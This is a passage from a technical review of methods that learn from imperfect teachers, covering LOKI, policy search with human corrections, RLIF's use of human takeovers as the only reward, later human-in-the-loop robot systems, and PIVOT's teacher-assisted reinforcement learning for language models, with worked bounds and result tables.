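Cheng and colleagues ran experiments on five simulated control tasks with a deliberately weak expert, a reinforcement learner they had stopped early. In a task with a two-legged walker, the expert took 100 rounds of reinforcement learning to reach its level. Imitation reached that level in about 15 rounds but never surpassed it. LOKI learned equally fast at first, kept improving after the switch, and matched a learner that had started with the expert's policy.

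They also tested a method that mixes both sources throughout training, with equal weight on the policy gradient and on an estimate of the expert's advantages. It beat the expert on the two simpler tasks, but on the three walking and hopping tasks it did worse than reinforcement learning alone. The mixed method used estimates of the expert's values instead of its action labels, so this isn't a clean comparison of schedules. Cheng and colleagues attribute the poor results to those estimates, which they had trained only on states that the expert visits.

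### Corrections as a guide to exploration

In *policy search*, a robot tries several variants of a movement, measures the cost of each, and shifts its policy towards the cheaper ones. The variants normally come from random noise. Celemin, Maeda and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement learning of motor skills using Policy Search and human corrective advice*, let a teacher produce some of them with corrective COACH:

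1. The teacher watches a trial and presses keys such as "left" or "up" to correct the movement while it runs.
2. The next trial starts from the corrected policy, so the teacher can see the effect. If the teacher gives no corrections, the algorithm returns to random noise.
3. After a batch of trials, the new policy is a weighted average of the variants, with weights that fall exponentially with cost.

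Suppose three trials have scaled costs of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the designer weights each one by exp(−cost/0.1). Their shares of the average are 99.3%, 0.7% and less than 0.01%, so a correction that ruined a trial has almost no influence. But the weights only rank trials within a batch, so if the teacher makes every trial worse, the update still favours the least bad one.

Five people taught simulated arms to pass through a given point 0.3 seconds into a half-second movement. With 50 joints, policy search with a teacher reduced the cost by 95% in about 25 trials, while policy search alone reduced it by 86.9% in 500. With 10 joints, adding a teacher cut the number of trials needed for a 95% reduction by a factor of 11.

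With a two-jointed arm, the teacher helped at first but later held back learning. The cost fell by 95% in 50 trials instead of 210, but policy search alone overtook the combination after 280 trials. By trial 500, policy search alone had cut the cost by 99.2%, compared with 97.9% for the combination, which left the combination with more than twice the remaining cost. Celemin and colleagues explain that people corrected the position of the arm's tip, and a two-jointed arm often has no joint movement that matches the correction. In those cases, the robot converted the teacher's correct intention into a bad action. Ending the corrections once progress slowed might have kept the fast start and still reached the lower final cost.

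A real arm also learned the ball-in-a-cup game, swinging a ball on a string and catching it in the cup. The combination found successful policies about four times as fast as policy search alone. An earlier version of the reward measured how close the ball came to the cup on its way down, so it gave zero whenever the ball didn't rise above the rim. Celemin and colleagues had to add a reward for height for learning from scratch.

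### The takeover as the only reward

A teacher's interventions can supply the reward for reinforcement learning, so no one has to write a reward function. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, give the example of a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision. A policy that copies the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment instead of avoiding the situation. Their method, reinforcement learning via intervention feedback, gives the robot a reward of −1 for the step just before a takeover and 0 for every other step. The teacher's actions stay in the training data as experience, but no loss trains the policy to copy them.

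The penalty spreads backwards to earlier decisions. With a discount factor of 0.99, a turn that always leads to a takeover ten steps later gets a value of about −0.90, even if the rescue goes well. Proxy value propagation can give the same turn a high value. The robot also can't accumulate positive reward by going in circles, since no reward is above zero.

RLIF assumes that the teacher steps in at the right moments, instead of assuming that the teacher acts well. In the simulations, the teacher acts using a policy and judges actions using a separate value function. The teacher takes over with probability 0.95 if the value of its own action exceeds that of the robot's action by more than a margin, and with probability 0.05 otherwise.

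Let V* be the best possible return, V_judge the return of the policy behind the teacher's judgement, and V_teacher the return of the teacher's own actions. The margin is δ, and ε is the share of the learner's states in which it acts differently from the judge or from the teacher, whichever is larger. The theorem limits the learner's shortfall to

min(V* − V_judge, V* − V_teacher) + δε / (1 − γ).

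For DAgger, Luo and colleagues derive the same bound without V_judge. Suppose the best return is 90, the judge's policy would get 88 and the teacher gets 80, with δ = 0.1, ε = 0.5 and γ = 0.99. The bound is then 2 + 5 = 7 for RLIF and 10 + 5 = 15 for DAgger.

Luo and colleagues conclude that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger, but comparing two upper bounds doesn't show this. The theorem also assumes that the teacher's own driving would never trigger a takeover. In the proof, the teacher takes over whenever an action is worse by more than δ than the one the judge prefers, so a teacher who meets this assumption can be at most δ/(1 − γ) worse than the judge's policy, which is 10 points in the example. The guarantee covers teachers who perform somewhat worse than they judge, but not the very weak ones in the experiments.

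Those experiments used a simulated hand that turns a pen and two simulated bodies that walk or hop. The table gives success rates for the pen and normalised scores for the other two, where 100 is the score of a good reference policy.

| Task | Teacher's level | RLIF | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 90 | 88.5 | 42.9 | 73.5 | 78.1 |
| Pen | 40 | 80.9 | 34.1 | 60.0 | 35.7 |
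| Pen | 10 | 64.0 | 28.3 | 28.5 | 8.9 |
| Walker | 110 | 109.0 | 106.5 | 53.6 | 57.9 |
| Walker | 70 | 99.7 | 75.6 | 44.8 | 20.5 |
| Walker | 20 | 102.9 | 19.1 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| Hopper | 110 | 109.2 | 93.8 | 80.3 | 70.6 |
| Hopper | 40 | 108.4 | 103.9 | 40.7 | 38.7 |
| Hopper | 15 | 108.0 | 75.1 | 25.2 | 19.5 |

With the weakest teachers, RLIF achieved several times the teacher's score, while HG-DAgger and DAgger mostly stayed near the teacher's level. Copying a weak teacher could even lower performance. On the hopper, HG-DAgger with the weakest teacher scored 25.2, well below the 64.8 scored by behaviour cloning from the recordings that every method started with.

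The information that took RLIF past its teachers probably came from the starting recordings and the judge. The recordings were 10 to 50 runs by good policies, even when the teacher was poor, and the judge was excellent. When Luo and colleagues gave the weakest walker teacher a judge trained on data from an agent at the 60% level, the score fell from 102.9 to 66.8. With a judge from the 10% level, it fell to 33.6. The teacher's skill no longer limits the learner in RLIF, but the teacher's judgement still matters a great deal.

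Random takeovers worked surprisingly well with a strong walker teacher, although their timing carried no information. This is probably because the penalty always falls on one of the robot's own actions and never on the teacher's, so the robot learns to prefer actions like the teacher's and still imitates the teacher to some extent without labels.

Using RLIF with a human teacher, a real robot arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. It succeeded in all 20 test trials after six rounds of teaching, which took 20 minutes. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with a success rate of 95% after seven rounds. RLIF is most useful for tasks like unfolding the cloth, where a reward would be hard to program.

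But a robot trained with RLIF can't learn to use the gap between the racks if the teacher takes over whenever it turns towards the gap. The takeovers teach the robot to avoid the gap, just as labels would, and the robot gets no other reward that could outweigh them.

### Robots with a task reward as well

Later robot systems keep the human interventions and add a reward for completing the task. *Res-HIL* (2026) describes HIL-SERL, an influential example, as combining initial demonstrations, human interventions and reinforcement learning directly on physical robots. The system stores the interventions with the robot's own attempts and trains on both. If the human's actions persistently conflict with the reward, the robot can learn to follow the reward instead, because it treats those actions only as more experience to evaluate.

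This creates a problem that RLIF doesn't have. Suppose the robot takes a wrong turn, the teacher drives it back, and the robot delivers the parcel. The run earns the full reward, so the wrong turn gets part of the credit. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) criticises existing methods for treating all steps of such a run alike, which misplaces credit in this way.

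The timing of takeovers can help to correct a policy. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) trains a model of the robot's surroundings to predict both the reward and the probability of a takeover, which the policy treats as a risk. *Res-HIL* freezes a policy trained by imitation and learns only a correction to it, using the timing of takeovers to shape the reward and the human's actions as labels for the correction. ConRFT, which *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) summarises as behaviour cloning combined with Q-learning, also trains the policy directly to stay close to recorded actions.

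This pull is a disadvantage when the human acts badly. *OHP-RL* (2026) assumes that interventions can be suboptimal and uses them as reference signals to shape the policy's updates, not as demonstrations to copy.

All these systems still need someone to watch the robot. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to take over most of the human's interventions by detecting unproductive exploration and bringing the robot back to more promising states. Compared with the best earlier systems, average success rose by 8.6% and human interventions fell by 57%.

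### A teacher, labels and a checked answer in language models

A language model that is rewarded only for a correct final answer can't learn from the reward if it never finds one. In the training method GRPO, the model writes several answers to a problem, and each answer's reward is compared with the group's average. If all the answers are wrong, the differences are zero and the reward has no effect on training. In *PIVOT* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the untrained student got at least one of eight answers right on only 0.4% of the problems in one of the number puzzles.

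PIVOT stands for "progressive intervention via online teacher correction". For each problem, the student writes six answers alone and two with help from a stronger model:

1. The student writes the first 512 tokens (pieces of words) of its reasoning.
2. The teacher continues from there, for up to 4,096 tokens in the logic games.
3. The student finishes the answer, and a program checks the result.
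4. GRPO trains the student on the reward for all eight answers. On the tokens that the teacher wrote, a second loss also moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The weight of the second loss falls from 0.1 to zero during training, so if the teacher and the reward continue to conflict, the reward should eventually prevail. The teacher still has some influence because it continues to write part of two in every eight answers.

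The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The student had 1.7 billion parameters for the logic games and 4 billion for the mathematics. AIME is a school mathematics competition.

| Training | Survo | Minesweeper | Kakurasu | Hard mathematics | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0 | 5.0 | 60.9 |
| Reward only | 0.05 | 1.9 | 0 | 20.7 | 60.6 |
| Reward, teacher writes the opening, no labels | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 22.1 | 60.0 |
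| Labels first, then reward | 39.8 | 13.4 | 1.4 | 8.8 | 60.9 |
| Reward, labels on the student's own text | 41.7 | 13.9 | 2.9 | 17.1 | 49.1 |
| PIVOT | 72.9 | 25.4 | 8.4 | 23.1 | 62.2 |

Reward alone barely helped in the games, where the student hardly ever succeeded. On the hard mathematics problems, reward alone produced a gain of 15.7 percentage points, compared with 18 for PIVOT, so the labels added little there.

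Yang and colleagues tested the role of labels more directly in Survo, a puzzle in which the student fills in a grid so that the rows and columns add up. When the teacher wrote the opening and the student trained only on the rest, the student solved 0.03% of the puzzles. Using only openings from correct solutions raised this to 0.14%. Adding labels on the opening, so that the student also learned to write it, raised this to 59%.

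They conclude that neither teacher-written text nor token labels are enough on their own. But they didn't test whether labels are enough without reward, because every method they compared also trained on the checked answers.

The student was already good at AIME, and the results there fit the calculation for a fixed label weight. The method that labels the student's own text kept the label weight at 0.1 throughout and lost almost 12 points, while PIVOT gained slightly. But that method also labeled every token the student wrote, including those after a mistake, so the constant weight may not have caused the loss.

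The choice of states mattered here, as it does for DAgger. In Minesweeper, help from the teacher after the student had written 512 tokens led to a score of 19.3%. When the teacher wrote those 512 tokens instead, the score was 14.8%, although the teacher's opening was probably better. (These tests used a version of the label loss that did less well in the games.) Waiting for 2,048 tokens lowered the score to 12.5%, partly because the student often ran out of space before answering.

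PIVOT's student still depended heavily on its teacher. With a teacher of 30 billion parameters instead of 4 billion, the student's score rose from 19.3% to 40.1% in Minesweeper and from 3.5% to 17.3% in Kakurasu. Yang and colleagues' tables don't include the teachers' own scores, so the experiments can't show whether the reward ever helped a student outperform its teacher.
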